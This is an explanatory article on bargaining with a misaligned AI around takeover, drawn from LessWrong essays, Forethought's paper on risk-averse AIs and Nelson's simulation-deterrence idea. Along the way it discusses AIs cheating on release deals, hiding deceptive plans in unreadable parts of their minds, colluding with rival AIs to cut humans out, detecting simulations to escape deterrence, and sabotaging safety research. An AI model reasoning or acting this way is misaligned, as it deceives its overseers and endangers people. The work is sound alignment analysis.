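# Bargaining with a misaligned AI after a takeover: asking it to spare humans or to give up control

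## Survival and control as two different demands

Bargaining with a misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) after a takeover is a thought problem about what humans could still get by agreement from an AI that has goals unlike ours and has already won. Most of the literature consists of essays and long comment threads on the internet forum LessWrong. In some of the bargains, humans ask the AI only to leave people alive on Earth, as in Matolcsi's (2024) *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. In others, they ask it to give up a large part of the universe, or to step down altogether. A good argument that the AI would agree to spare people may not show that it would agree to these larger demands.

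A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers and humanity want. Takeover is the point at which an AI holds power that humans can no longer take back. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) excludes from its definition cases in which the AI buys its power from humans and largely keeps its side of the deal. In those cases humans have power to bargain with, but after a takeover in the strict sense they own nothing the AI cannot take.

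Sparing means the AI leaves humans alive and free on Earth but keeps control of everything else. Handover means it gives power back, either to humans or to a successor AI that serves them.

### Why a victorious AI has no ordinary reason to bargain

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against the common assumption that an AI with a whole solar system at its disposal would leave Earth alone. He calculates that Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for us. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault does not send a stranger that amount merely because he can afford it.

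Humans could not trade their work for Earth's sunlight if an AI could make more from that sunlight than they could, because it would have no use for them as suppliers. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a country gains from trade even with a neighbour that is worse at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example with hot dogs and buns in which both countries save hours of labour by specialising. But the calculation assumes that both workforces continue to exist, and it does not compare trading with a neighbour to taking the neighbour's land. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but many went to the glue factory because their work did not always cover the cost of their hay.

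Humans may also be a danger to the AI. Soares (2023) points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. An indifferent AI might find it easier to remove them than to guard against their next attempt.

These arguments concern an AI with no motive to keep people alive. Even a faint motive could be enough for it to spare them, because it would give up so little by doing so. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment under Soares's essay, guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so a tiny preference either way would decide whether it killed them. He and Yudkowsky agree that sparing humans would take few resources, but they disagree about whether the AI would have any motive to do it.

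An AI that has taken over might spare humans because it happens to care about them a little, or because someone offers it resources in return. The offer would have to come from someone whose resources the AI has not already taken. That could be humans in some other world where things went well, a civilisation running a simulation in which the AI lives, or aliens.

### The demands in order of size

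The things humans might ask for run roughly as follows, from least to most.

1. Preserved brain scans. The AI records people's brains and stores the data, or runs the recordings as simulated minds ("uploads"). Redwood Research puts the cost of keeping humans only as uploads at around one trillionth of the AI's resources, but counts an upload as a death if the person would reject it on reflection.
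2. Some living humans. The AI might keep a population in a shelter while its industry boils the oceans outside.
3. Everyone alive and free on Earth, which is what sparing means. The AI has to protect the planet as well as the people, and Redwood Research still expects this to cost less than a billionth.
4. The solar system. Humans eventually get the Sun and the other planets too, and with them room to grow.
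5. A large share of the universe, with half as the usual figure. "The universe" here means the part that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach before it met aliens or ran into the limit set by cosmic expansion.
6. Full handover. The AI gives up its power, perhaps keeping a guarantee of its own safety.

Matolcsi offers more for better treatment, from two planets for uploads or a surviving population up to ten for leaving everyone alone.

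The big jump in scale is from the solar system to a share of the universe. Soares, who comments under Matolcsi's post as So8res, treats one star as about 2⁻⁷⁵ of everything reachable, or one part in 4 × 10²². Half the reachable universe is therefore about 22 orders of magnitude larger than the solar system.

For demands lower on the list, the size of the demand is a poor guide to how much the AI gives up by meeting it. Keeping people alive mostly delays the AI, because its industry has to grow a little more slowly. Redwood Research thinks this delay is probably a bigger loss to the AI than the matter it forgoes. One commenter under Matolcsi's post concludes that getting the AI to give humans eventual control of the solar system looks feasible, because most of the sacrifice is in not killing them early on.

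### The ideas behind the bargains

An agent has linear returns if it values each extra unit of resources as much as the last. The standard example in this literature is an AI that maximises the number of paperclips and values the millionth as much as the first. Diminishing returns mean valuing each extra unit less than the one before, as a hungry person does with slices of bread. An AI that wants only to survive, or to finish some large but limited task, would have steeply diminishing returns, and Matolcsi expects it to care little about gaining or losing one planet.

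Base reality is the physical world, as opposed to a simulation run by someone inside it. According to the simulation argument, if simulated copies of a situation far outnumber the original, anyone in that situation should suspect that they are in a copy. Similarly, a shop assistant who knows that most customers this week are inspectors in disguise has reason to be polite to all of them. Matolcsi traces the idea of using such doubts to restrain an AI to Rolf Nelson, who proposed it on the SL4 message board in 2007.

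Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does. For example, suppose two old friends have lost touch, and each lives in the town where the other's elderly mother lives. Each visits the other's mother because they know each other well enough to predict that the favor is being returned, and each would stop if that prediction changed.

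The distant party in these trades is often in another branch of history. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, the world splits into many branches, and every outcome that physics allows happens in some of them. The branches carry different weights, which play the role of probabilities. Humans who succeed in one branch cannot send anything to humans who fail in another, so they can only help by doing something in their own branch that an AI in the other would value and could predict.

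Whether an AI would respond to that depends on how it makes decisions. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best physical effects, which can leave the agent worse off. In a standard example, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will give her a lift to town if he predicts that she will pay him from the cash machine there. Once she is in town, paying does her no further good, so a traveller who follows CDT would keep her money. The driver is a good judge of character, so he foresees this and leaves her in the desert.

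Updateless decision theory (UDT) tells an agent to choose the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it is in. From the desert, a policy of paying looks best, so the traveller pays at the machine, and the driver gives her the lift because he foresees this. Logical decision theory (LDT) is the wider family that includes UDT. It tells an agent to choose as if its choice sets the output of every copy or prediction of its reasoning. The driver's forecast is such a prediction, so on this view the traveller's choice at the machine also settles what he foresaw.

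The philosophy behind this is unsettled. Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, says in the comments on Matolcsi's post that he no longer fully endorses it, though he still finds it better than any other specific approach. Anthony DiGiovanni replies that he cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason to act as though he cared about worlds that do not exist.

An AI that follows causal decision theory would ignore a reward in another branch, because nothing it does can cause that reward. It might still behave well for simulators, because its behavior would cause them to reward it. Matolcsi wants humans to run actual simulations partly to influence such AIs.

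### The condition for a trade between worlds

Let p be the total weight of the worlds where humans win by building an AI that serves them, and 1 − p the weight of the worlds where the AI wins. p can differ from our confidence that humans will win. Soares, in a remark that Matolcsi quotes, notes that a person can give humanity a 20% chance without believing that humanity succeeds in 20% of the branches from here. The outcome may already be nearly fixed and look open only because of our ignorance.

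Suppose humans promise the AI a share f of the universe where they win, and ask for a share c where they lose. Count each world's universe as one unit. With no deal, an AI with linear returns gets everything where it wins and nothing elsewhere, which comes to 1 − p. With the deal it gets (1 − p)(1 − c) + p·f. Subtract one from the other, and the AI gains only if

p·f > (1 − p)·c

Humans cannot give more than everything they have, so f cannot exceed 1, and c must stay below p/(1 − p). Soares describes the same condition in a comment on Matolcsi's post. He says that surviving humans devote a larger fraction of their universe to the AI's goals than the AI devotes of its universe to theirs, and that the ratio depends on how much reality each side has. Another commenter, avturchin, takes p to be about 10% and arrives at ten planets of paperclips for each planet of humans. The exact break-even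 is nine, so ten leaves the AI a small gain.

Some invented values of p show how differently the condition treats the two kinds of demand.

| Weight p of worlds humans win | Payment f needed to obtain one billionth | Payment f needed to obtain half |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | more than 1 billionth | more than half |
| 1/10 | more than 9 billionths | no payment is enough |
| 1/1,000 | more than about 1 millionth | no payment is enough |
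| 1/1,000,000 | more than about 1 thousandth | no payment is enough |

Once p, the chance that humans win, falls to one third, they can't get half the universe from the AI even by offering everything they have. Matolcsi accepts Soares's objection that nobody can buy half the universe from such an AI with less than half, and asks for one planet instead. Humans could still get a billionth of the universe if they won only one world in a million, but they would have to give up a thousandth of everything they own in the worlds they win.

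Lucius Bushnaq reaches a similar limit from ordinary bargaining theory. In his comment under Matolcsi's post, Alice and Bob both want a pie, and both expect Alice to win a fight for it with probability 1 − p. They may settle with Bob keeping a slice of size O(p), which shrinks at least in proportion to p. Running more simulations of Alice does not enlarge Bob's slice. Bushnaq does not know whether humanity's slice would give it an hour, a year or a billion years. Ryan Greenblatt replies that a hundred-millionth of expected resources should be enough to keep people from being killed.

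The condition is a minimum because it assumes that the universes are equally rich, that the AI cares about what happens in other worlds, that it can predict what humans would give it in return, and that humans can work out what it wants. If any of these assumptions is false, the deal gets worse or fails.

With diminishing returns, c no longer has a ceiling. Suppose an AI gets 99% of its possible satisfaction from half the universe, and p is one tenth. If it gives up the other half, it loses 1% of its possible satisfaction in nine tenths of the worlds, an expected loss of 0.009. Receiving enough in the remaining tenth to reach just over 9% of full satisfaction would make up for that loss. The paperclip maximiser would have refused the same demand whatever it was offered, which is why proposals for a handover tend to assume an AI that wants something limited.

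### Why humans might want the trade

If humans also had linear returns and agreed with the AI about p, there would be nothing to trade, because any gain for the AI would be a loss for humans. A deal can help both sides only if they value the same things differently, which they plausibly do. For a paperclip maximiser, sparing Earth would mean giving up some matter and accepting a short delay, but it would save everyone that most people know.

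Let s be the share of a universe that humans would give up in a world they won in exchange for Earth being spared in a world of equal weight that the AI won. Humans gain from the trade if (1 − p)·s exceeds p·f, and the AI gains if p·f exceeds (1 − p)·c. Some f satisfies both conditions whenever s is larger than c, provided that humans have that much to give. If sparing Earth means giving up a billionth of the AI's universe, humans need only value Earth's survival at more than a billionth of theirs. In his comment under Soares's essay, Christiano thinks they value it at much more than that.

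This depends on the moral view of whoever holds the resources. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing wherever it occurs, would see the trade as giving up several planets' worth of good lives for one. Matolcsi concedes that the trade is a bad deal on this view, but he wants it because he does not want his friends and their children to be killed. Another commenter under Soares's essay thinks most people likewise care far more about whether they and their families die than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares grants that people say such things when asked, but he guesses that on reflection they would find they had been mistaken.

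In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Wei Dai raises a different worry about s. Dai argues that people today have strongly diminishing returns to money, partly because they spend it on practical ends and run out of good opportunities. Utilitarians of the far future would spend on what they value for its own sake and would not run out in the same way, so even a hundred-millionth of their resources would be a far bigger sacrifice to them than it sounds to us. Matolcsi is sympathetic to the utilitarian view. He would give up resources to have Earth spared, but he would still call it a huge tragedy if humanity kept Earth and lost everything else.

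## Asking for control or a large share of the universe

Some people who know a little about logical decision theory expect a paperclip maximiser to leave humanity a few stars, out of something like courtesy between sophisticated agents. Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) replies to them at length, largely through a dialogue with an imagined optimist. The central bargain is for half the universe, which a human hopes to receive from an AI in return for letting it out of a box. The human has something to offer while the AI is boxed, but the AI would have to keep its side of the deal only after a takeover, when nobody could force it to.

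### Whom an LDT agent cooperates with

In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, a predictor sets out two boxes. Box B holds $1,000. Box A holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only box A, and nothing if it expected you to take both. An LDT agent takes only box A, because it treats its choice as determining what the predictor expected. Soares opens with a parable in which a being named Omicron fills both boxes regardless of what it expects the agent to do. The LDT agent then takes both boxes because that makes it richer, which was also its only reason for taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

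The predictor in the original puzzle doesn't have to be very accurate. If it is right with probability a, taking one box yields a × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both yields (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better when a exceeds 0.5005. But the predictor's action has to depend at least slightly on what the agent will do, and Omicron's action doesn't.

The same holds for cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two LDT agents who can predict each other will cooperate. But against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, an LDT agent defects and gets 5, because the rock will "cooperate" whatever the agent does.

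Soares allows that LDT agents can end up being kind to rocks if enough of the others they deal with insist on it. Suppose only a tenth of the opponents an agent might meet are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents who would cooperate even with a rock. With the payoffs above, an agent that exploits rocks averages 1.4, and one that cooperates with everybody gets 3. Soares doubts that many others do insist on this. Their influence depends on how much they own, and he thinks all the aliens an AI might meet are together unlikely to offer it as much as half a universe.

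Humans who build a misaligned AI by accident are in the same position as the rock. They would have built the AI however it was going to treat them, so it gains nothing by treating them well. One commenter under the essay recalls that Yudkowsky's early discussions of decision theory seemed more hopeful, because in them a smart player would cooperate with a human in a one-off dilemma. By that reasoning, people could "cooperate" by building a misaligned superintelligence, and it would return the favour. Another commenter replies that this works only if people's choice to build the AI depends on how it will behave, and at present they have no way to make their choice depend on that.

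LDT is disputed. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's version, defends taking both boxes even when they are transparent and nearly everyone who takes both leaves with only $1,000. An AI that reasoned this way would be an even worse bargaining partner, because it would keep everything once it had escaped, just as the traveller who follows CDT keeps her money once she is in town. Soares's assumption that the AI follows LDT is therefore the more favourable one for the optimist.

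### Letting the AI out for half the universe

Soares doubts that the two sides would ever negotiate. He repeatedly says that the AI "hacks through you like butter", meaning that it would manipulate whoever held the key. He also expects that a bureaucracy would make the decision and would release the AI because a competitor was close behind. For the sake of argument, he then imagines a person who is immune to manipulation and holds the only key.

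This person looks over the AI's code, does not fully understand it, and puts the chance that it will keep its promise at 50%. A 50% chance of half the universe is worth a quarter of it in expectation, which seems better than anything the next misaligned AI would offer, so the person opens the box. But someone who reasons this way would open the box for every AI that looks like this one, including those that will keep everything. When the AI has finished expanding and is deciding how to use its resources, it can consider whether the person would have acted differently if it had been planning to cheat. The person was guessing and would have opened the box anyway, so the AI loses nothing by cheating and gets twice as many paperclips.

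Soares gives no formula here, but one follows from his set-up. Let r be the chance that the human releases an AI that would hand over a share c of the universe. Let t be the chance that the human releases one that looks similar but would hand over nothing. An AI with linear returns does better by being the kind that pays only if

r·(1 − c) > t

To get half the universe, the human needs r to be more than twice t. For example, a human who lets out 90% of the payers must let out fewer than 45% of the cheats. Under the "50% chance it pays" rule, r and t are equal, so the AI has no reason to pay anything.

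A misaligned AI deciding whether to give humans control or a large share of the universe would consider whether their decision to release it depended on whether it would do so. People shown a range of AI designs would approve the aligned ones more often, but this doesn't show that the decision to release that particular AI depended on what it would give them.

An AI willing to hand over the promised share has a strong motive to make its mind readable, so that the human can see this. It has an even stronger motive to look readable while planning to cheat. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password in a part of its mind that humans can't read clearly. An alien superintelligence reads the password, understands that the AI cooperates with anyone able to find it, and cooperates in return. The AI can then cheat the humans and still trade with the aliens whose cooperation it values. Some aliens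 might refuse on principle to deal with such an AI, but that would deter it only if trade with them were worth more to it than the half of the universe it gained by cheating.

Other AI projects weaken the humans' bargaining position. If a rival laboratory is a few months behind and will release its AI without conditions, the two AIs can make a deal that excludes the humans. One commenter gives an example in which the boxed AI wants paperclips, the rival's AI wants staples, and the humans insist on half the universe. The boxed AI would do better to let the rival AI come into existence, provided the rival fills three quarters of the universe with paperclips and one quarter with staples. Both AIs would gain and the humans would get nothing, and the AIs could find a split they both prefer whatever share the humans demanded.

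The humans would also have to see exactly what share the AI was offering, and specify what they wanted built with it precisely enough for an alien mind to build the right thing. Soares concludes that anyone who could do all this could probably build an aligned AI and would not need the bargain. If people can check that an AI will do good things because of a complicated deal, it should be easier to check that another AI will do good things unconditionally. They could keep the misaligned AI suspended until it wrote the code of a successor that they could verify would spend 99.9% of the universe on human values and 0.1% on paperclips. If it refused, they could switch it off and try another.

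A commenter doubts this last step. All the AIs the humans might produce could foresee the tactic and adopt a common policy of refusing anything worse than an even split. Each AI would then expect 500 times as much as it would get by accepting its 0.1%. People in experiments often reject insulting offers in a similar way, even when refusing leaves them with nothing. The same commenter thinks smaller bargains could work if humans were immune to manipulation and could read the AI's mind in full.

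People can only guess how much harder alignment is than verification. Soares is not sure whether people could learn to read an alien mind well enough to trade with it without also learning how to build an aligned one, but he would bet against it. The argument about the release decision depends only on the premise that people today cannot tell an AI that will keep its side of a deal from one that will not, and nobody in the thread disputes that.

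### Simulations, refunds and threats

The optimist in Soares's dialogue then suggests that people might train the AI in a series of ever more realistic games, so that it would never be sure it had reached base reality and would keep treating humans well in case they were watching.

Soares expects the AI to notice when the simulations end and it is in the real world. The real world contains vastly more computing power than any simulation people can run in it. It is also the first world in which the AI finds a convincing account of how it came to exist. The AI could make trades on a stock market and watch the reaction, which would be hard to fake without simulating the human brains behind it. Or it could factor a very large number. Finding the factors can take enormous computing power, but they are easy to check, so a correct answer proves that the computing power is real. A commenter adds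 that the simulators need more computing power than the AI they are trying to fool, because the AI can build a planet-sized computer inside the simulation and use it to calculate an answer.

These tests give evidence against simulations that people could run with today's technology, before the AI gains power. They give weaker evidence against simulations run with the resources of a whole galaxy. Soares asks why simulators with those resources would reward kindness to humans in particular, when they might just as well reward an AI for pursuing its own goals efficiently, or for making corkscrews.

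In the next variant, the humans promise that if the AI gives them half the universe, they will use some of it to run many copies of the AI in its earlier situation and reward the generous ones with paperclips. By the simulation argument, the AI should then expect to be one of the rewarded copies.

Asking for a large share of the universe fails because the deal would leave fewer paperclips in total. If the AI keeps everything, there is one universe's worth of paperclips. If it gives up half and the humans spend 1% of the universe on the reward, there are 0.51 universes' worth. Adding copies of the AI doesn't change this, because this AI values the total number of paperclips in the world, regardless of which copy gets the credit. The total stays below one universe's worth unless the humans return everything they received.

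The optimist therefore imagines an AI that cares only about its own stream of rewards, with 1 as the highest score. In the few worlds where humans survive, they would run huge numbers of copies of this AI and give a score of zero to each copy that betrayed them. Soares calls this a threat in the technical sense, because the humans commit to harming the AI to change what it does, even though doing so leaves them worse off. He expects an agent that follows logical decision theory (LDT) to ignore the threat.

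An agent can have good reason to accept a reward for doing something and yet refuse to do it to escape a punishment. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gang demands $100 a month from a baker and threatens to burn the bakery down if he refuses. The fire would cost the baker $10,000 and the gang $500 in risk and trouble. Once the gang arrives, paying is cheaper for the baker. But a gang that can foresee a refusal has no reason to come, because it would spend $500 and collect nothing. Now suppose a miller offers the baker flour for $100 that will make $150 worth of bread. The miller also stays away if he foresees a refusal, and then the baker misses a $50 profit. The baker's best policy is therefore to refuse gangs and buy from millers. An agent that chooses among policies will follow this one even when a gang has already arrived.

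The optimist objects that humans might be mad enough to carry out the punishment anyway. Soares answers that they would have to spend the resources even after seeing clearly that the threat had failed. If people make a threat because it might work, they care whether it works, so the AI has reason to refuse. If they would punish the AI whatever it did, it also has no reason to change its behavior. Even if humans really are creatures who take revenge no matter what they lose by it, giving in to them would encourage other agents to make themselves equally vengeful and hide the evidence that they had done it on purpose. An AI that expects to meet many clever strangers therefore has reason to refuse even those who sincerely mean to carry out their threats.

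Soares presents this as a strong guess about which agents an AI will meet, without claiming to have proved it. A commenter points out that the misaligned AI is in a sense threatening humans too, so the line between the two sides is harder to draw than the essay suggests. The line depends on what each side would have had if the other had left it alone. A gang leaves the baker worse off than if it had never existed, while a miller leaves him better off. Humans who give the AI part of a universe they have won are more like the miller, so Soares's objections to threats don't apply to them.

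### The price of half the universe

What humans offer the AI in worlds they win has to meet the condition in the previous section, p·f > (1 − p)·c. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.2 and humans ask for half the universe in the worlds they lose. Then 0.2·f must exceed 0.8 × 0.5, so f must exceed 2, and humans would have to give the AI more than twice the universe in every world they win. Even if they offered all of it, they could get slightly less than a quarter of the universe in the worlds they lose.

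Even that purchase would not benefit people with linear returns, because they would lose whatever the AI gained. A reply under Soares's essay makes the same point about survivors in neighbouring branches. They already have a universe to use as they like, so they gain nothing by filling half of it with paperclips in exchange for half a universe elsewhere. Any resources used up in making the trade would leave them worse off.

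People with diminishing returns gain by spreading their holdings across worlds. On terms where the AI only just breaks even, they would want at most the same share in every world, which is one fifth in this example. For some people, nearly all of the gain would come from the first tiny share. Another commenter says that a very small fraction of the universe would come close to satisfying their wants. They would take a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people, including those they love, over a 1% chance of any outcome, however good, and a 99% chance of extinction. Someone with these values has a good reason to bargain with the AI for a planet but hardly any reason to bargain for half the universe.

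### The same arguments against a smaller demand

The longest-running complaint about the essay is that it sets out to refute the idea that an AI would leave humanity a few stars, but mostly argues against the idea that it would leave humanity half the universe. A commenter who makes this objection accepts the arguments against large shares but thinks the essay fails to show that a misaligned AI would refuse to use between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on living humans. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* likewise presses Soares to engage with the arguments that an AI might care about humans a tiny amount.

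Near the end of the essay, Soares agrees that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier than a star. But the AI could still make a great many paperclips from a star, so it will want something in exchange.

In the formula for the release decision, r now has to exceed t by only about one part in 2⁷⁵ for a single star. Soares claims that a human's decision depended on the AI's honesty by less than that, which seems absurd. But ruling out a possibility at odds of 2⁷⁵ to one takes only about as much evidence as 75 independent coin tosses, and an AI willing to spend a star's worth of resources could scan people's brains and see that they had been looking in the wrong place.

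Seventy-five tosses are few, but they have to be independent. If the AI has a mistaken theory about how humans decide, every observation it interprets with that theory shares the mistake, so collecting more observations will not bring the odds down to 2⁻⁷⁵. Even if the decision to release the AI depends very slightly on the AI's own choices, that might not favour humans. One commenter suggests that an AI could see faint logical connections between its choices and almost everything, including that decision. People could not steer such an effect towards a good outcome, so the outcome would be as random as before.

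The table sorts Soares's arguments by the size of the demand, for an AI with linear returns.

| Argument | Against half the universe | Against one star or less |
|---|---|---|
| Humans released the AI without knowing whether it would pay | Holds unless they release payers more than twice as often as cheats | Holds only if the AI can rule out a minute dependence |
| People able to verify the deal could build an aligned AI instead | Plausible | Plausible for a deal over release, but irrelevant to payment from other worlds |
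| The AI could tell a present-day simulation from reality | Strong | Weaker, because a slight doubt may be enough |
| A refund out of the AI's own concession cannot cover the loss | Holds | Holds |
| An LDT agent ignores threats | Probably holds | Probably holds |
| Humans in other worlds cannot afford the price | Holds if they win a third of the worlds or fewer | Fails unless they win almost none |

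The arguments reinforce one another against a request for half the universe, but only some of them hold against a request for a single star. Those show that an AI will not reward people for letting it out when they were guessing, and that threats and refunds will not change its decision. They leave open whether someone with their own resources could buy humanity's survival. Soares partly concedes this point. He accepts that friendly aliens might buy stored brain scans from the AI and give the people in them somewhere to live, but insists that this would be due to the aliens' compassion rather than the AI's decision theory.

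The commenter who objects to the essay also warns that an AI willing to spend a tiny fraction of its resources on humans might still kill hundreds of millions of them during a conflict, or because it was racing against other misaligned AIs.

### Paying an AI not to take over

Humans could instead make their offer earlier, while they still hold power. An AI considering a takeover attempt that might fail has something to lose, and humans can offer it resources they still own.

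*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research group Forethought, considers an AI with linear returns that gives itself a 50% chance of seizing the universe and would be left with nothing if it failed. The attempt is worth half the universe to the AI, so humans would have to offer more than half to deter it. That offer would give away most of what they wanted to protect and could put the AI in a good position to seize the rest. The AI also might not believe the offer.

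The more the AI doubts that humans will honour their promise, the larger the share of the universe they have to offer it. Let q be the AI's chance of a successful takeover, h the chance that the humans honour their promise, and x the share they offer. The AI accepts only if h·x > q. If q is 50% and h is 51%, x has to exceed about 98%. If h is below q, the AI would reject even an offer of the whole universe.

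Humans would have to offer this AI a lot even for a small favour. Suppose they want it to complete a safety task that would lower its chance of taking over from 50% to 49%. *Risk-Averse AIs* estimates that humans would have to offer it almost 2% of the universe in return.

The paper's remedy is to train AIs to be risk-averse in resources, which means giving them diminishing returns. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The recommended form is

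u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. However rich the AI gets, its utility never rises above 1. With α at 0.01, the first $394 already brings it to about 0.98, so the rest of the universe can add only another 0.02.

If this AI faces the same choice as before, with a 50% chance of taking over and a 51% chance that humans pay, taking over is worth 0.5 to it and cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). Cooperating is worth more once x exceeds 100 × ln 51, or a little over $393 (*Risk-Averse AIs* gives about $394). If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI with an α of one millionth would behave almost like a linear one with only $1,000 at stake, but it too would give up its chance at the universe, for about $3.9 million.

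An AI can be too risk-averse. One that cared too much about certainty would steal $10 if it were 99% sure of getting away with it, rather than behave well for a 51% chance of $394.

These deals require the AI to think payment is more likely than a successful takeover, and *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful AI would not think so. After a takeover, q is 1, so no promise of payment can be more certain. A month earlier, the same AI might have accepted a few hundred dollars. The paper therefore proposes that humans make deals with weaker AIs, or with an AI at an earlier stage of training, and pay them to help align the stronger ones that come later.

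It is not yet known whether developers can instil the right kind of risk aversion. The paper conjectures that training an AI to be risk-averse in money and computing power would also shape its underlying goals, because an AI that wanted paperclips without limit and understood what money could buy would have no reason to act risk-averse. Risk aversion would be a much weaker safeguard if the AI had only learned to act cautiously in training, when the stakes were small.

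Some AIs may need no such training because their preferences are easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that mostly wants to help and cannot yet overpower its developers, but whose drive to score well makes its safety research sloppy. Developers could simply give it the high score. The essay warns that a satisfied AI might try less hard, and that more ambitious misaligned goals might become its main motive.

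### Whether either side would believe the other

An AI has unusually good reasons to distrust an offer. Its developers control almost everything it sees and can train false beliefs into it. *Risk-Averse AIs* says that developers and users will probably make fake offers to test or trick AIs, which would make real offers less credible. If payment is due far in the future, the AI must also consider whether a transformed society would honour the offer.

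Small offers are much easier to make credible. A company can pay 10 cents a day for years and build a record that a capable AI could check, but it can't build a record of handing over half a universe. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests actually paying AIs during training and use, and keeping certain channels free of fake offers. Companies could also set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests. The paper's most far-reaching measure would be to let AIs legally own property and sign contracts.

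Without such rights, even a payment the AI has already received may be worth little to it. Someone could freeze the account or take the money back, and the AI could not go to court. A payment it can use up at once avoids this problem, but suits only an AI that wants something in the near term. An AI that wants to influence the distant future needs assets that last, and these are the easiest to confiscate and the most useful in a later attempt to take power.

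An AI company also lacks the authority to make large offers, because it does not own the universe and cannot bind the people who will. Even if everyone alive would rationally give up a large share of the future to avoid a takeover, no one can agree to that on their behalf, and many would think the risk too small to justify giving up so much.

If AI progress is fast, the chance to make a deal may also be brief. While an AI is weak, developers can get most of what they want from it by supervision alone, and once it is strong enough to be confident of winning, nothing they can credibly offer will be enough.

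Humans also have to trust the AI, and how much depends on what it offers. If an AI reveals that its earlier copies sabotaged some research, people can check the research and reward the AI if the confession is true. A promise never to attempt a takeover requires much more trust. Humans can confirm that the AI has kept the promise so far, but if it later succeeds in taking over, they will no longer be able to withhold the reward.

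## Asking only that humans be spared: the simulation proposal

An offer made before a takeover stops working once the AI is sure it will win. Matolcsi's proposal is meant for an AI that has already won, or believes it has. Such an AI still can't be sure that the world it has conquered is real. Humans who had aligned their own AI could make it less sure by running many convincing simulations of a world on the verge of takeover and rewarding the AIs in them that spared people.

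### Rolf Nelson's promise

The idea goes back to a message Rolf Nelson posted to the SL4 list in 2007. He imagined that in 2040 either someone builds a friendly AI and all is well, or a rogue AI gets loose whose only goal is to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to do this, which would kill everyone as a side effect. Nelson assumed that nobody could make the friendly AI more likely, and asked what a person in 2007 could still do to deter the rogue one.

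Nelson's answer was to promise publicly that, if the friendly AI arrived, he would ask it around 2050 to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have been, with the same beliefs, goals and observations. He would run the copy until it believed it was about to destroy humanity. If it went ahead, he would shut it down before it finished the calculation C. If it rewrote its own code to become friendly and found a harmless way to do C, he would let it finish. The real rogue AI of 2040 would have read this promise on the internet, and it could not be sure whether it was the original or the copy.

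Even a small suspicion that it is in a simulation would be enough to make this AI choose to become friendly. Let σ be the probability it assigns to being in one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original has a 99.9% chance of finishing C if it takes the Earth and a 95% chance if it doesn't. Taking the Earth succeeds only if the AI is the original, so its chance of success is 0.999 × (1 − σ). Becoming friendly gives the AI a 95% chance either way, so it is the better choice once σ exceeds about 4.9%. The threshold is low because taking the Earth adds so little to the original's chance of finishing C.

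Nelson asked for much more than sparing humans, because an AI that rewrites itself to be friendly gives up its power. He could ask for this because C is a small, finite task that a friendly AI could complete while leaving almost everything for humans.

He also made a second version in case he had picked the wrong promise. In it, he promised to ask the friendly AI which promise, made in 2007, would have done most to turn a rogue AI friendly, and then to act as if he had made that one. He saw some danger that the friendly AI would quietly refuse to help, and he gave the plan a low but non-zero chance of working.

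Turchin (2021) argues in *Message to Any Future AI* that the promise is the weak point, because the rogue AI may not believe that Nelson will have access to a friendly AI in 2050, that a friendly AI could model it accurately, or that anyone will ever build one.

The AI's own reasoning could also defeat the plan. The blog that published *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) is about the same idea, and an earlier post there lists six ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations, or it might wrongly rule them out. Its makers, who believe their own world is real, might build that belief into it as an axiom, or an evolutionary process might produce the same axiom because it was useful. The AI might create a large number of simulated copies of itself. Or its goals might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or forbid it to be manipulated by rewards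 and punishments.

The blog argues that the AI is irrational in the first four cases, because AIs in its situation would on average achieve more of their goals if they took the possibility of simulation seriously. But an irrational AI can still kill everyone. The blog rates the chance of success as small and suggests the attempt may be worth making anyway, given the stakes.

The philosopher Adam Elga had already described a human version in his 2004 paper on "Dr. Evil", a villain about to attack the Earth. The villain learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, and that the duplicate will be tortured unless he surrenders. Elga concludes that a rational villain should surrender because he can't tell which of the two he is, though Elga admits he is "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion. *Adam Elga on deterrence* guesses that Elga himself would not surrender.

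### Bostrom's anthropic capture

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom named this idea "anthropic capture", which happens when an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and therefore tries to behave in ways the simulators would reward. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists it among the ways to control an AI without changing its goals, along with confining the AI and setting tripwires that shut it down.

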